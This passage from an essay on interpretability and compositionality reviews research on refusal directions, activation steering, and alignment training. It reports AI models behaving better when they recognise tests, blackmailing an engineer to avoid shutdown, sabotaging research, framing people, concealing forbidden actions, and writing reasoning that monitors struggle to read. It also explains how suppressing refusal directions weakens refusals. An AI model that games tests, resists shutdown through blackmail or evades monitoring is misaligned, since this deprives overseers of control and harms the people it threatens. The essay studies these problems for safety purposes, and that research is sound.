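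Wollschläger and colleagues looked for this effect in real models. They took the known direction and a new one at right angles to it, and intervened on each in turn while the model processed 128 harmful instructions. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last word and the direction they had not intervened on. Suppressing either direction made the later layers express the other less strongly. A researcher who described each direction separately, using runs without interventions, would mispredict what happens when one changes.

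They therefore propose a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ pass it if, at every layer l in a chosen set,

cos(x_l, λ) = cos(x_l without μ, λ) and cos(x_l, μ) = cos(x_l without λ, μ),

where x_l is the activation at that layer and "without μ" means that the experimenter has suppressed μ there and in the earlier layers. The test covers indirect influence through intermediate layers, which right angles ignore. By adding this requirement to their search, Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that barely influenced each other and still affected refusal more than random directions did. The effect became weaker with each further direction. This may mean that a model has only a few independent mechanisms for refusal, or that the search becomes harder as the requirements accumulate.

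Independent representations can still have effects that combine in a complicated way. In the smallest Gemma model, intervening on more of the independent directions at once kept increasing the effect on refusals, but the gains shrank after the fourth. Combining several versions of the original direction, taken from different layers, didn't increase the effect, so those versions probably reflect one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues describe the gains from independent directions as additive, but percentages can't keep adding as they approach 100. As with the 40% in the invented example, whether the effects add depends on the scale.

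A search that rewards directions for their effect might also find parasite features, which the network does not use. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this worry by showing that some input texts change how strongly a model expresses one of the directions. They also note that they trained all their directions on the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding entirely distinct mechanisms.

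### What a refusal direction represents

Even a direction that passes the independence test needs the right label. Researchers usually find the refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The model both classifies the harmful requests as harmful and refuses them, so the difference could represent either the classification or the refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues call the direction found this way both a "refusal direction" and a "harmfulness direction".

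The two labels imply different explanations when the model refuses a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as a gardener's question about weed poison. If the direction represents harmfulness, the model has misclassified the request as harmful. If the direction represents only refusal, the model may have classified the request correctly and made the error afterwards. A developer would correct these two errors differently.

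Wollschläger and colleagues strengthened their directions while models processed 128 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse. This result fits both the label "harmfulness" and the label "refusal", since a model that had come to treat a harmless request as harmful would also refuse it. To decide between the labels, researchers would have to strengthen the direction and check by some other means whether the model still classified the request as harmless. If it did, harmfulness and refusal would be two parts that an explanation could combine in four ways, including a harmful request that the model recognises as harmful but answers anyway.

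The label "refusal" is also incomplete. Researchers identified the original direction by its role in refusal, but it contributed to truthful answers as well, much as the feature for law in Texas contributed to answering a question about Dallas. Suppressing the original direction lowered the largest Qwen model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 70.8 to 63.3. Suppressing the direction that Wollschläger and colleagues found lowered it only to 67.9, because their search penalised changes to the model's answers to harmless requests.

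### Steering several things at once

These experiments use steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations, or subtracts it, to strengthen or weaken some behaviour. If steering vectors combined predictably, developers could study each one separately and then use several together.

Any two steering vectors can be added, but the effect of adding both can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x − 1.5), where x is normally 0 and each of two steering vectors raises x by 1. Either vector alone leaves the neuron at 0, but both together raise it to 0.5. An experimenter who tested the vectors one at a time would conclude that neither affects the neuron, and combining those two "no effect" labels would wrongly predict that the neuron stays at 0 when both are added. An explanation of this neuron is still compositional if it gives the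 amount that each vector adds to x and the threshold of 1.5.

A steering vector's effect also depends on the layer where it is applied. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) reports that steering Llama 2 worked about as well for coding in general as for writing Python. The two vectors may mostly affect the same thing, if Python made up much of the code in the model's training data, but nobody outside the company can check this because the data are private. At the first layer, though, steering that should have removed coding ability improved it, which the paper calls confusing. A description of the intervention as "reduces coding ability" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the layer.

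### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Steering has already changed what a developer concluded about a real model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a case from Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and then chose the most ethical action. In the invented example, suspicion of a test raised the rate instead.

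Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into many features, did no better despite years of work on them.

The 8% is the rate at which the model would misbehave if it suspected nothing only if two assumptions about composition hold. The vector has to carry awareness of tests and little else, and the rest of the network has to respond to its removal as it would to a situation that raises no suspicion. If the subtraction also weakened the model's ethical reasoning, 8% would be too high. It could be too low if some awareness remained, and Google DeepMind's account does say that the subtraction only partially solved the problem. The DeepMind team considers it a core difficulty of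 such work to show that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness and not from side effects.

One way to check would be to subtract the same vector in situations that the model already treats as real. If the first assumption is right, the model's behaviour there should hardly change. A rise of several points would suggest that part of the 8% was a side effect. The main practical conclusion does not depend on either assumption. Because the model's recognition of the tests could explain the 0%, Anthropic could no longer treat that figure as evidence of good behaviour outside the tests.

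### When alignment training carries over

Training raises the same question about untested combinations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, was good enough for chat but did not carry over to the dilemmas, where the models had to act through tools.

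The gap resembles the untrained combinations with "jump" in SCAN, with safe behaviour and tool use as the missing combination here. One remedy also resembled the word swaps that later helped networks with SCAN. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to the old training conversations and varied the instructions that came before them. The tools were useless for the requests in those conversations, but harmful actions in the dilemmas still became substantially rarer.

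They also compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4. The rates in the table are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Size in tokens | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
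| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting for compositionality because the roles change between training and testing. In training, the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, while in the tests the model faces the dilemma and has to act. An ethical principle learned in one role evidently affected behaviour in the other, just as a network trained on examples with the octopus only as the eater might still handle examples where it is eaten. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the rate was 19%.

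Training a model on dilemmas similar to those in the tests improved its test scores but not its results on separate automated audits of its behaviour. The model trained on advice did best on the audits overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had also trained on artificial dilemmas of this kind, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the symptom that would have revealed the problem.

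None of this is direct evidence about internal parts. Training should carry over broadly if a model learned honesty as a separate part that it combines with any situation, and narrowly if it learned "honest in situations like these" as a unit, much as Lippl and Stachenfeld's models tied part of a sum to the pair of numbers that produced it. But the experiments suggest another possible explanation for broad carry-over. The training may have changed one general expectation about AI characters instead of teaching principles that the model combines with new circumstances. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training is thin, a model falls back on expectations of AI characters that it formed from earlier training text. The models behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable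 AIs, none of them about blackmail, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Other evidence on whether alignment training generalises is mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These new tests cover failures that public benchmarks already measure, so they show less about failures nobody has described yet. Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less favourable, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

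Unwanted behaviour can carry over as well, and it is hard to trace to particular training examples. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up from training on another model's answers, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples left these traits in place, but keeping the prompts and replacing the answers with a different model's removed them. If each example added its share to a trait, deleting the examples should also have weakened the trait, unless their share was negligible. The replacement answers probably counteracted the traits. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the remaining data sustain the traits.

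These studies of refusal, steering and training are presented as tests of whether directions are independent or whether training generalises, not as tests of compositionality. Their findings bear on compositionality only when someone specifies the parts and what each contributes, then derives a prediction for the combination. None of the training experiments does this.

### The case for complete reverse-engineering

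Some researchers think that only an account of the whole network can give such predictions reliably. According to Lindsey, the long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. This is close to the idea of an explanation that is compositional over components, though it does not explicitly require parts with the same label to be interchangeable.

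testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post by a pseudonymous author, recalls the original motivation by quoting a 2021 paper by Elhage and others. They compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped that it would explain known safety problems, reveal unknown ones and perhaps even help researchers anticipate the problems of models that did not yet exist. The last two hopes are hard to fulfil with an explanation of selected parts, because an unexplained part might be the one that matters in an untested combination.

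*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the best current argument that the aim is achievable. It argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In 2023 an automated study that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, Cammarata's team counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimated that about 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

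Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's job grows in small steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

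If the hypothesis is right, researchers can use the network's own neurons as parts, which makes choosing the parts, the least settled step of a mechanistic explanation, much easier. They would still have to show that the neurons' descriptions combine, and the label "adds a small number" did not. Researchers might likewise be able to label a neuron clearly as responding to the Titanic without knowing what it contributes to a model's decision to hide a mistake. To find out, they would have to study neurons together with their circuits, as Cammarata proposes.

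Others defend the aim without claiming that success is near. One commenter on the Alignment Forum post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world. On this view, requiring research to produce useful results within ten years would discourage people from seeking the deep understanding that alignment may require.

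### The case for partial explanations

Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, moved most of its effort away from complete reverse-engineering, disappointed by the progress that it and others had made. The obstacles it lists include many features overlapping in the same neurons and layers, the error that remains when sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and self-repair, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Modern models also work through long chains of reasoning and use tools repeatedly, so the algorithm to be explained extends far beyond one pass through the network.

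The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a safety goal. In one such task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. Correct predictions also count, such as predicting that a small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. Google DeepMind points to the work on Sonnet 4.5 as a case where a highly incomplete understanding was useful. The team still regards complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and wants to judge it by success on such tasks too.

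One idea about generalisation has already fallen short by this standard. Contrary to the team's expectation, a detector built from the interpretable features of a sparse autoencoder mostly did not hold up better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary one. Interpretable parts did not guarantee reliable behaviour in new conditions, which is also a warning for the more ambitious programme. In the replies on the Alignment Forum, another commenter defended the pragmatic approach, arguing that most progress in the world comes from partial improvements of this kind.

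Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes that during 2026 it shifted its priorities substantially towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may become less able to notice problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the need to investigate real incidents, including AI systems' cyberattacks on real targets and attempts to conceal forbidden actions.

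Partial explanations are more useful for some safety tasks than for others. Investigating one incident requires an explanation of a single run, which needn't hold in other circumstances. A monitor needs a signal that reliably accompanies misbehaviour. In the invented example, a monitor that tracked the features for the dishonest shortcut could catch many of the bad runs, even if nobody understood why a goal conflict and suspicion of a test make each other worse. But it could raise the alarm only after the two circumstances had occurred together. To learn beforehand that the combination was dangerous, the developers would have to test it or know how the parts combine.

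The monitor also depends on the shortcut features meaning the same thing in new combinations, where nobody has checked them. Developers can test this for a few features much more easily than they can explain a whole network. Even a complete list of explained parts might not be enough for predictions about arbitrary combinations, since small errors in the explanations can grow from step to step. Such a list also would not ensure that the model's values were consistent from one situation to the next, which is part of Queloz's harder challenge.
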